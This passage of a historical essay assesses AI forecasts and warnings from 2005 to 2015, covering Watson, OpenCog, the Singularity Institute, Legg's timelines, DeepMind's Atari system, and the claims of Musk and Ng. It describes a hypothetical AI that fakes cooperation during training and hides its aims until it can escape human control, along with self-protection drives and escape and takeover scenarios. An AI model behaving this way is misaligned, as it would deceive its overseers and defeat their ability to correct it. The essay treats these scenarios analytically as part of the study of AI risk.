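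Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that was skeptical of an intelligence explosion, later described recent successes, including Watson, self-driving cars and machine learning in general, as "both exciting and somewhat concerning" in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He thought large data sets, more computing power and better sensors were combining with AI techniques to speed up the field. His concern was reasonable, and he identified some of the right causes. But he was asking scientists and policymakers to think about how society would absorb such systems, and he didn't say that Watson might improve itself.

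### Watson in medicine and business

Aaronson reported that people he spoke to at MIT questioned whether Watson was a general question-answering system or just a machine for playing *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci and colleagues had some evidence that it was more general. They had tried Watson's design on a standard research test with simpler questions, where it got about 35% right. After they added components from older systems and retrained the final ranking, it got more than 60%, better than the older systems did on their own.

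Medicine was much harder. Ferrucci described plans for a version that would suggest diagnoses, show its evidence and ask doctors for missing information. The day after the match, someone on Aaronson's blog mentioned a medical deal but added "I doubt it", and called doubting it a good way to bet.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a project in 2012 to have Watson advise doctors on cancer treatment. A University of Texas audit found that the center had spent $62 million on the project without using Watson to treat patients, and the project stopped in 2016. IBM also built Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients. One test case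 involved a patient who was already bleeding, and the system recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

*Jeopardy!* had provided many thousands of old clues with agreed answers, which Watson needed to learn how much weight to give each of its scoring programs. Cancer treatment has no similar set of agreed answers, because doctors often disagree about the best option and it can take years to learn whether a treatment worked.

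The business results were also disappointing. In 2014 IBM said it would invest more than $1 billion in a new Watson division, and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped for $10 billion a year in revenue within a decade. IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies with health data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion, and the business became Merative. IBM used the name again in 2023 for watsonx, a set of tools for building products with language models.

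### Why winning was a poor guide to risk

Watson answered clues using programs written for answering questions, so its success was not evidence of other skills. It could not have written even one of its own scoring programs, whereas a person who could beat Jennings and Rutter could probably learn many other things, including programming. It is natural to infer the same about a machine, and some of the people who played practice games against Watson joked about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

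The size of a system's audience didn't indicate its later importance either. IBM chose *Jeopardy!* largely because millions of people would watch. Few people outside the field noticed AlexNet's win twenty months after Watson's, but it mattered far more to the systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026.

A better guide was what each design needed in order to improve. Cyc needed a person to write each new rule. Watson could take in more text automatically, but by 2010 most of its progress came from people writing new algorithms that each improved it by half a percent. The designers of a neural network could often improve it by making it larger and giving it more data, with much the same program. In 2012 there was only a little evidence that this would keep working, but it was a reason to watch neural networks more closely than Watson.

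## Small projects that set out to build general intelligence

IBM never said Watson was meant to become a mind. Between 2005 and 2015, most of the people who did say they were building one worked in very small groups, and many expected to succeed within about a decade. The best known of them was Ben Goertzel, who had judged Watson fairly well but found his own project harder to judge.

### Novamente and OpenCog

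Goertzel had been refining one design since about 1996. From 1998 to 2001 he had a 45-person research team at Webmind, a company that ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. He continued the work at a smaller company, Novamente. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute paid programmers to turn some of Novamente's code into the open-source project OpenCog.

The design gave several kinds of reasoning and learning one shared store of knowledge, a network of nodes and links. Some nodes would stand for things a person could recognize, such as a block. Others would form as the system learned, and might have no obvious English name. Goertzel (2010), in *What would it take to move rapidly*, mentions the test case that ends his 900-page book on the design, in which someone tells a robot, "Build me something surprising out of blocks." The parts would work together roughly like this:

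1. Language programs turn the sentence into links in the network.
2. A reasoning program called Probabilistic Logic Networks draws uncertain conclusions from what the network holds. It might work out that a plain tower probably won't surprise anyone.
3. A learning program called MOSES searches for small programs that do a job well. It might look for a procedure that builds something less ordinary.
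4. Each part stores its results in the network, where the other parts can use them.

Goertzel expected the methods to make up for each other's weaknesses. People would then have to teach the finished system about the world, much as parents teach a child. He called this first stage an "AGI toddler".

In October 2010 he estimated that 33 people could build the toddler in about five years for $25 million, or for as little as $10 million with more of the staff outside the United States. He said it might take as few as three years or as many as eight. A few hundred ordinary four-processor computers would probably be enough to run it. He put the design at about 40% implemented, though he warned that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a brain does. In January 2012 he said "maybe 50%". At that rate, programmers would have finished around 2018, if the design was right.

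Goertzel was confident because he thought current computer science showed that each part of his design would very likely work roughly as expected, and that the whole should then reach human level. But if there were ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 35%, and someone would still have to make them work together. A former volunteer complained under the post that OpenCog had too many philosophers and not enough engineering. Goertzel answered with a list of recent work, much of it by single programmers or students, and blamed the slow progress on a lack of money.

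The forecast is hard to score because it depended on funding that Goertzel didn't have. In 2012 he was still spending much of his time on narrow AI projects to pay his mortgage. The best available check is his earlier work at Webmind. He employed more researchers there than he was now asking for, for about three years, and didn't produce an AI with a toddler's abilities. He said Webmind had taught him what not to do, which is plausible, but an investor had good reason to expect the next attempt to run late too.

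### The "Scary Idea"

Many comments on the funding post were about whether Goertzel would destroy the world. One reader was glad he had no money. Another apologized for hoping that Goertzel's life's work would fail, but said humanity's existence seemed a bit more important.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, replied on October 29. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He couldn't find a full argument for it anywhere, so he put one together himself. The essay, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also published, lists four premises, and Goertzel accepted only part of the argument:

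- **A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.** He found this reasonably plausible, but in later exchanges he called it irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind.
- **Human values are fragile, so a roughly human-like set could soon turn into something with no respect for them.** He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal over history.
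- **Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite likely improve itself too fast for anyone to stop.** He thought this possible, but only after a system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.
- **Such a takeoff would very probably end badly unless the design was provably safe.** He had no strong view on the odds and expected to learn them from experiments with early systems.

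He also doubted that provable safety was possible with realistic amounts of compute. His own attempt at a provably safe design, GOLEM, needed far too much. He preferred to build toddler-like AIs and robot helpers, study how they behaved, and develop theory alongside experiments.

The record up to late 2026 fits the third answer fairly well, since AI systems became more capable over years rather than suddenly. People also learned much about how AI misbehaves by testing real systems, as Goertzel had recommended. Neither fact shows whether a much more capable system would be safe. Goertzel's belief that an AI raised with care would turn out well was also an intuition.

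### What people at the Institute told him

Yudkowsky had argued with Goertzel about Novamente for years. In one mailing-list exchange he described a programmer who creates a completely selfish AI and corrects it whenever it fails to cooperate. As long as the AI depends on its programmer, cooperating is in its interest, so the training appears to work. Once it is much more intelligent, it no longer needs people, and it hides this until they can't stop it. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to accept that he wasn't ready to build something smarter than a human, but didn't ask him to abandon Novamente. Goertzel replied that he would need experience with AGI systems to find out whether a theory of AI morality was necessary. Yudkowsky thought such experience could be misleading in exactly the cases that mattered.

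In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". Yet three years later the Institute helped pay for OpenCog and gave Goertzel the title of director of research, reportedly in part to gain credibility with donors. When a LessWrong user asked how this fit with the earlier warning, Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". Asked how much of Goertzel's harmlessness was sane thinking and how much was perceived impotence, he replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." So he did not expect Novamente to succeed.

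Others at the Institute gave Goertzel the warning without this qualification. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, who worked there, had told his students in 2010 that superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was "ALMOST SURE to destroy humanity". When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. When he objected, she said that the risk was at least not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had nearly the same argument with five other people connected with the Institute, including Yudkowsky. One of them, Michael Anissimov, had promised him a rigorous written case, but it hadn't arrived.

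Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting that it was an intuition. He agreed that the idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

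This was a concession, and Goertzel was right to ask for it. A risk above zero is a good reason to be careful, but claiming that such a risk exists is very different from claiming that extinction is nearly certain. Goertzel was less convincing about Omohundro's drives. He thought they would apply only if many separate AIs competed for resources, but Omohundro's chess robot has reasons to protect itself and acquire computers even if no other AI exists. Goertzel also suspected that a highly intelligent system would drift away from a "stupid" goal, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. A reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* objected that some intelligent people are obsessed with pi.

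### Dangerous if it works

Together, Yudkowsky's statements mean roughly that Novamente would kill everyone if it worked, but that it wouldn't work. Only a project that works and does no harm would count against the warning, and Yudkowsky thinks there is almost no chance of that. The warning and the prediction of failure therefore need separate scores.

Yudkowsky's prediction, "It won't work", was right, since neither Novamente nor OpenCog produced an AGI toddler. He deserves only a little credit for it, because his short answer gave no reasons and such doubt was common by Goertzel's account. Goertzel complained that a typical university AI expert would tell an investor that human-level AI was centuries away. A single failure is also weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If a skeptic gave OpenCog a 0.1% chance of success and an optimist gave it 30%, the skeptic assigned its failure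 a probability only 1.4 times as high as the optimist did (99.9% against 70%).

The Institute's warning that OpenCog would be dangerous if it worked can't be judged right or wrong, because OpenCog failed. The Institute would have said the same of almost any such project, so the warning gave outsiders no reason to watch OpenCog in particular. The readers who begged Goertzel to fail seem to have heard only this half of the Institute's judgment.

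### The Institute's own seed AI

The Institute itself had started out as a small AI project. In a 1996 essay quoted by Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI does the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. Successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Yudkowsky calculated from the hardware of the time that the series would end in 2021, and added that he would "like to do it sooner". The calculation assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research.

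Yudkowsky led the founding of the Institute in 2000. Goertzel remembered supporters saying that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to make AI reliably friendly. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later review by Ben Garfinkel. A LessWrong user recalled a 2002 interview in which Yudkowsky said he had actually guessed 2008 to 2015 a few years earlier and gave the wider range to be conservative.

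The Institute also began designing Flare, a programming language for seed AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. It shelved Flare within a year, after its staff decided that inventing a language only showed how little they understood the theory. At this stage, Yudkowsky sometimes changed his mind in ways that made the task look easier. A note on *The Plan to Singularity*, his early strategy document, calls its strategies obsolete partly because a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought.

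By 2005 he was advertising for seed AI programmers. He wrote that a deeper theory would let the project get by with fewer people, but that "those few people will have to be brilliant". He said he knew people who had understood his published theory on the first try and still weren't good enough. That same year he warned about Novamente. Both men were relying on a small team and a theory that nobody had shown to work.

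The aim then changed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from 2008, Yudkowsky criticized his younger self, "Eliezer2001", for not saying "Stop" after noticing the problem of friendliness. He wrote that he hadn't really felt then that nature was allowed to kill him. One commenter understood the new plan as solving friendliness first and building a powerful AI only afterward, and called it risky. By late 2010, according to Goertzel, the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011) put the Institute's spending at about $500,000 a year, a tenth of what Goertzel wanted for OpenCog. The notes describe salaries, a fellowship program and a conference.

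Yudkowsky later disowned everything he wrote before 2003, including the 2001 forecast and Flare but not the 2005 advertisement. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky's published regrets are mainly about ignoring the danger, rather than about being too confident that he could build AGI. The disavowal is a good reason not to treat the 2001 dates as his view in 2008, but they still count as a missed forecast by someone who was building the system himself. The 2005 advertisement gives no date, but it shows that he still had confidence in a very small team after the period he disowned.

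### Özkural's forecast

Eray Özkural, an AI researcher with a small company in Turkey, was as confident as Goertzel and much more dismissive of the danger. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, he wrote, "We believe we can achieve trans-sapient performance by 2018." He defined this as better-than-human performance on a "sufficiently wide" benchmark, but wouldn't describe the benchmark because his research was confidential. Asked how many people worked at the company, he said such work didn't need more than five or six. He also gave OpenCog a significant chance of succeeding by 2018.

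Özkural called the fear of human-level AI pseudo-scientific. He wrote that his program was a tool and that he could program an agent so that it never wanted to leave its box. When another user asked how he could be sure of this after the system had redesigned itself 20 times, he had no good answer.

The forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading, because no system in 2018 outperformed people across a wide range of tasks. Özkural was right that his program was harmless, but it never did what he promised.

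### Whether the builders' confidence meant anything

| Year of forecast | Builder | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | AI beyond human level by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed; the Institute stopped trying to build it |
| 2010 | Goertzel | AGI toddler in three to eight years, if funded | No toddler, but he lacked the funding |
| 2014 | Özkural | "Trans-sapient" performance by 2018 | Missed |
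| 2015 | Goertzel | Human-level AGI in one to two decades | Open until 2035 |

Goertzel continued his work, and the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduced him as the designer of OpenCog, the founder of the company SingularityNET and the chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the robot Sophia. Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, describes him as the leader of the OpenCog Foundation, so the project outlived most of its rivals. The AI systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026 came from other projects.

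The builders' confidence in their designs seems to have been almost useless for predicting whether those designs would work. Özkural and the young Yudkowsky were at least as sure of success as Goertzel, though they had far less working software. The builders also misjudged what they lacked. Goertzel wanted more programmers and thought a few hundred computers would be enough, while Yudkowsky wanted a deeper theory and a few brilliant people to apply it. Like Watson, OpenCog depended on people to write and connect its many parts, which more compute alone would not have supplied.

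Their confidence in the field as a whole was better founded. Goertzel's 2015 forecast was earlier than those of most experts he had helped survey in 2009, and in 2026 it looks far more reasonable than the centuries he expected a university professor to predict. But believing that general intelligence was fairly near did not help an investor choose which small company to back. DeepMind, founded in 2010, also set out to build general intelligence, and its founders' ambition would have sounded much like Goertzel's.

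## Warnings and dismissals about deep learning and DeepMind

DeepMind's ambition resembled OpenCog's, but its researchers trained neural networks by trial and error, while OpenCog's programmers wrote many separate programs for reasoning and learning and tried to make them work together. Very few people understood before 2015 why this difference mattered, though understanding it would have shown them which projects to watch. Neural networks were an old technique with a poor record, and the people who worried most about AI had other designs in mind.

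### Yudkowsky's objection in 2008

A neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This method, called backpropagation, dates from 1974.

In a November 2008 essay, Yudkowsky explained backpropagation clearly and with some respect. He said it involved deeper mathematics than simple logical deductions like Cyc's, and that it worked well on a wide range of problems. He mainly objected to the way enthusiasts marketed neural networks as a revolt against rigid logic, and still called them revolutionary even though they hadn't produced real AI in thirty years. He didn't think those thirty years proved anything by themselves, but he wrote in the comments that he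 was "no fan of neurons".

A month later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a conversation with someone who asked whether his AI would use neural networks. He answered, "I think emphatically not." The other person thought it was wonderful that neural networks solved problems in ways nobody understood. Yudkowsky replied that people's ignorance couldn't be what made a network work, and that someone who didn't understand an AI couldn't predict that it would do any good.

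He then listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a supercomputer that does as many operations per second as a human brain, and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complex enough to be intelligent.
- Enter a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
- Scan a human brain in detail and copy it.
- Use an enormous amount of compute to evolve an AI by natural selection.

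He accepted that copying the brain or evolving an AI would eventually work, given enough time and resources, but he did not say the same of neural networks on a supercomputer. Yet that proposal comes closest to how people built the systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026, although it leaves out the vast amounts of training data and the better network designs, such as the transformer, that those systems needed. An investor who took the essay seriously would have avoided the most promising item on the list.

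Some of Yudkowsky's readers guessed better. One expected AI to involve a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody would understand. Hanson pointed out that some systems are just a mass of details, and asked how often insights as big as the ones Yudkowsky hoped for had occurred. Another reader urged Yudkowsky to look at current research instead of old slogans, and recommended Andrew Ng's work at Stanford.

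A commenter posting as Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who co-wrote a 1969 critique of simple networks, made a more technical objection. He argued that a network without loops can't tell whether a picture contains one connected object or several unless it has about as many layers as the picture has points. He admitted that he had no decent proof, and the claim is wrong. If each stage of a network links any two points that the previous stage had connected to a common neighbor, the distance it can trace doubles at every stage, so about twenty stages are enough for a path of a million points. Such a network would have to be extremely wide, though, and training might never find the right weights.

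Yudkowsky's worries about safety have held up much better than his doubts about whether neural networks would make progress. In a book chapter published in 2008, he described neural networks as opaque and hard to make transparent. His nightmare was a world with powerful, mature and public AI techniques that could produce unsafe AI, but couldn't produce safe AI without redoing decades of work. He also warned against leaving safety theory until late, noting that researchers had taken 17 years to get from the first simple networks to backpropagation, an idea that looks obvious in hindsight. A reader objected that the problem had not become clear until 1969, so the delay was only five years. Even five years would be a long wait for a safety theory if powerful AI had already arrived.

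LessWrong users have since argued about how to judge what he wrote. His defenders say that he never denied that neural networks could work, and that he objected to them because nobody could make them safe. They point out that he praised a robot that learned to run in about a minute using a network of some twenty neurons. But he did so because its builders had studied the biology and knew each neuron's equation, which isn't true of the large networks that people trained later. His critics quote passages in which he mocked the enthusiasts, including one that compared an artificial network's resemblance to a brain with a voodoo doll's resemblance to its victim. One user suggested that even if he had seen the networks' potential, he would have kept quiet for safety's sake, but then it would have been more natural not to write about them at all. The critics have the better case. His chapter gave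 a good reason to fear neural networks if they became powerful, but nothing he wrote in 2008 would have led a reader to expect them to become powerful before other designs did.

### The monkey in the playroom

Many people ignored this line of research for the simpler reason that its results looked feeble. In the 2009 thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, one user argued that nobody familiar with the state of the art could be alarmed about an imminent FOOM. The user cited as evidence a 2005 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, worked on the paper, and a leading conference published it. Its algorithm was long and complicated, but the test involved a monkey in a room of five squares by five, with a light switch and a bell. The user did not expect the monkey to "bust out of his playroom and take over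 the world", at least not soon.

The user looked at some of the best published work, saw how little it could do, and drew a conclusion only about the near future. This was a sound way to judge the systems of 2009 but a poor way to judge the potential of reinforcement learning, because a result from 2005 showed only what the method could do with the compute and networks of that year. Reinforcement learning later became an important part of training language models to reason, and Barto shared a Turing Award for his work on it.

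Someone replied that humans and great apes have very similar brains but different effects on the world, so a team might get a sudden jump in ability by combining existing techniques in just the right way. DeepMind did get a jump by combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, both existing techniques, but the result was nowhere near dangerous.

A user in the same thread wrote that the next step toward dangerous AI might be rebuilding Eurisko, but could also be "running a neural net on a supercomputer". The remark was a parenthetical aside, next to a joke about somebody making a video game called "Operant Conditioning Hero". The mention of neural networks was a lucky guess rather than a judgment anyone could have acted on, because the user gave no reason to expect more from them than from Eurisko and ranked rebuilding Eurisko at least as high.

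### Shane Legg's case for neural networks

Shane Legg did give reasons. He had studied theoretical models of superintelligent machines under Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and by 2009 he was working among neuroscientists at University College London. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

Legg was interested in deep belief networks, which Geoffrey Hinton had introduced in 2006. Researchers trained such a network one layer at a time, and each layer learned to recreate the patterns it received from the layer below. They needed labelled examples only at the end. Hinton demonstrated a related method to Google's staff in 2007 using handwritten digits. The demonstration was not alarming, but the method could learn from unlabelled data, which was far more plentiful than labelled data.

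On October 31, 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s, desktop computers would do 10^15 calculations a second, AI researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building brain-like general AI. Some would get promising results and then access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But there would still be no practical theory of how to make such an AI safe.

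Two months later, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) predicted when human-level AI would arrive. He thought 2025 was the most likely year, gave 2028 as the mean of his estimate, and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He had been predicting roughly 2025 for ten years.

He thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13 calculations a second, and he had read that weaker cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He saw the algorithms as the remaining obstacle. Leading neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and he noted that machine-learning researchers had independently developed a similar method. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, and expected little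 help from neuroscientists on it for at least five years. He guessed that deep belief networks or something like them could do what the cortex does within ten years.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range required Legg to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and cognitive science, who disagreed very strongly. Legg wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." He answered that few people followed neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

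Shulman's objection was fair, and Legg soon widened his range. In 2009 he left no more than 10% for all years outside 2018–2036 combined. In a 2011 interview with a LessWrong user, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, leaving 10% for the years after 2050 alone.

In the same interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity soon after AI reached human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought awareness of the danger was too low, but worried that companies and governments might start an arms race if they secretly panicked.

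His answer about self-improvement was unusually good. He expected that once human-level AI existed, the people who understood how it worked would scale it up well beyond that level, and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast, or could be impossible because even the best algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more compute. AI hadn't gone through either stage by late 2026, but until then it had advanced largely through people scaling up systems they had built.

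Most of Legg's predictions are specific enough to check:

| Legg's expectation | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The fastest supercomputer does 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 | A machine first did this on the standard test in 2022 |
| Neural networks or similar methods do the cortex's job by about 2020 | Neural networks became very capable, but through newer designs than deep belief networks |
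| Neuroscience supplies much of the design | It contributed little to language models |
| One "proto-AGI" with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language by the end of 2019 | Separate systems had these abilities in 2019; DeepMind's Gato combined several of them in 2022, but not hearing |
| No practical theory of safe AI by the early 2020s | Correct |
| Human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 | Still open |

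Legg has kept to his timetable. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects an AI with the full range of human abilities, including those of great scientists and composers, three to six years after minimal AGI.

He was wrong about several details, and his Halloween talk gave a lot of attention to the AIXI approximation that played Pacman, which turned out to matter much less. But anyone who heard him in 2009 would have learned to watch neural networks trained on fast hardware, and why. Three years later AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards, won the ImageNet contest.

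### One design for 49 games

In the 2011 interview, Legg also said that one milestone suggesting human-level AI was close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind achieved the first part within a few years.

The company tested its programs on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In December 2013 it described a system that had learned seven games. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) presents the full version, called a deep Q-network, which received only the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score. Nobody told it the rules, or which part of the screen it controlled. It learned in a loop:

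1. A neural network looks at the last four images and estimates, for each possible action, the total future score that would follow.
2. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in case it finds something better.
3. It saves what it saw, what it did, how many points it got and what it saw next.
4. It picks saved moments at random and adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates become more accurate.

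To improve an estimate, the program needs something to compare it with, even though it doesn't know the final score yet. It uses the points it has just received plus the network's own best estimate for the next screen, discounted by 1%:

target = points now + 0.99 × best estimate for the next screen

Suppose an action in the brick-breaking game Breakout earns one point, and the network estimates that the best action from the next screen is worth 10 more. The 10 is discounted by 1%, so the target for the first action is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If the network had estimated 8 for that action, training raises the estimate a little. Over millions of repetitions, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the later points they made possible.

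DeepMind tested the system on 49 games and found that it performed about as well overall as a professional games tester, though its results varied widely from game to game. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

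Some people saw DeepMind's Atari system as a step toward general intelligence because the researchers used the same learning program, network design and settings for all 49 games. Watson's builders, by contrast, had written many programs for a single game. DeepMind's system also handled raw images, which Joel Veness and colleagues had thought unrealistic for their AIXI approximation. Veness had since joined DeepMind and worked on the system.

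But only the learning program was general. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. A network that had mastered Breakout could not play Boxing, so the second half of Legg's milestone had not been reached. The deep Q-network itself was harmless, but it was some of the best evidence available before 2015 about its line of design, because it showed that one method could learn many different skills without people rewriting it each time.

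### Musk's five and ten years

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had done so to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not to make a return, because he thought the outcome could be dangerous, according to BGR's *Elon Musk*. He mentioned the *Terminator* films, and when the interviewers asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

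On LessWrong, some users were pleased and others thought Musk was doing harm. One pointed out that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research rather than safety engineering, so Musk's good intentions didn't make his funding any safer. Others disliked the *Terminator* reference. One user had long dismissed everyone who feared AI because the fears always seemed to involve evil robots, and had changed his mind only after reading about an AI that destroys humanity just to make more paperclips.

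Musk's next warning was closer to the paperclip argument. At a conference in October 2014, he said that AI engaged in "recursive self-improvement" would have a very bad effect if its utility function was detrimental to humanity. He gave the example of a self-improving spam filter that decides the best way to end spam is to get rid of people (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). The example reasonably illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, but it was useless as guidance about which AI to watch, since spam filters were among the least likely programs to start improving themselves.

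In November Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. He wrote that AI was advancing incredibly fast, and that people without direct exposure to "groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He expected the risk of "something seriously dangerous" to come within five years, or "10 years at most". He added that the leading companies believed they could stop bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet, but that this remained to be seen.

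Musk's comment soon disappeared. Some LessWrong users suspected that an impersonator had written it, partly because "10 years at most" seemed too confident for Musk. But his spokespeople confirmed that he wrote it and said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. That makes it better evidence of what he believed, since he apparently wasn't trying to alarm the public.

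By the time the first window closed in November 2019, DeepMind's programs had beaten top human players at Go and the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write fluent but often muddled paragraphs. None of these systems could have escaped human control.

By November 2024, when the longer window closed, chatbots had hundreds of millions of users and could write working programs. Some people had used AI to do harm, for example by cloning voices for fraud, but no digital superintelligence existed. If Musk meant that one would escape, as his own comment suggests, he was wrong about both the shorter and the longer window. The speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic began only in October 2025, and it was not itself a disaster.

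Musk could be right only on a much looser reading. He wrote about a "risk", and a risk can exist without leading to anything. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, the LessWrong thread about his comment, one user was ready to count the prediction as true if bots eliminated 10% of jobs and caused massive unrest, or if they solved captchas as well as people and made anonymous communication online impossible. Within ten years, programs did learn to solve captchas well, but anonymous communication survived. If such a wide range of outcomes counts, it is hard to say what would have proved Musk wrong.

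One commenter guessed that Musk had been talking to Legg. If so, Musk had treated Legg's forecast as a deadline. By Legg's numbers, the chance of human-level AI by November 2024 was only about one in three, and Legg wasn't certain it would be dangerous. Musk seems to have learned which laboratory to watch from people who knew the field, but the certainty seems to have been his own. He later said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, a prediction that could still prove right.

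### "Narrow AI" and overpopulation on Mars

Several LessWrong users told Musk's admirers to calm down. One wrote that meeting chief executives and watching demonstrations didn't make an investor an expert. Another, with a technical background in AI, saw "massive hurdles" that would take longer than five or ten years to overcome. The user was confident nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon, because DeepMind's work was firmly grounded in "Narrow AI" technologies like machine learning.

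The prediction was right, at least for the ten years that Musk had mentioned, but the reason given for it was poor. Machine learning later produced general-purpose language models, so the fact that DeepMind used machine learning was no evidence that its systems would stay narrow. A better argument would have been that each Atari network could play only the game it was trained on, or that no system of the time could do even a small part of an AI researcher's job.

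The same user wrote that the most advanced AI only took an input and produced an output, and that nothing in its design could get around this. The user didn't expect that to change soon. Chatbots in 2022 still largely fitted this description, but developers soon turned them into agents with little change to the underlying networks.

A user on the other side called DeepMind's work "very definitely AGI" because of the range of problems its programs could learn. This person argued that if those programs were easy to control, people should conclude that AGI was easier to control than they had thought, rather than that it was further away. In the first claim, the user recognized something the critics had missed, since the range of things a method can learn is a better guide to its future than what it has learned so far. But being able to control a program that plays Breakout is weak evidence about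 whether people could control one that understands its own situation and could plan around its makers.

To test such beliefs, another user offered to pay someone $100 immediately in return for a huge sum ten years later if there was no AGI. Paying first meant the bet could still appeal to a believer who expected money to be worthless by the time they won. Nobody in the thread accepted, and anyone who had would have lost the bet.

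The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and later helped start Google's deep-learning team. In March 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that people might settle Mars one day and that it might become crowded, but he saw no point in working on that yet.

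Ng understood deep learning far better than Musk did. His group at Stanford had been among the first to train large networks on graphics cards, and he was right that the systems of 2015 posed no such danger. His comparison also contained the reasonable argument that people can't do much useful work on a problem when they don't know what form it will take. Legg had made a milder version of this argument in 2011, saying that any abstract analysis of AI safety would be shaky until people had a concrete idea of how AGI would work.

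But Ng's comparison also implied that the problem was very distant, and that it would develop slowly and visibly, because a planet takes generations to fill up. Eleven years later, AI was doing much of the work of building AI, though nobody had set foot on Mars. Ng knew how the networks worked, but he could not infer from this how quickly they would improve. He gave no reason to expect AI to develop slowly and visibly, and Good's argument was a reason to expect the opposite.

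### Two investments for the same reason

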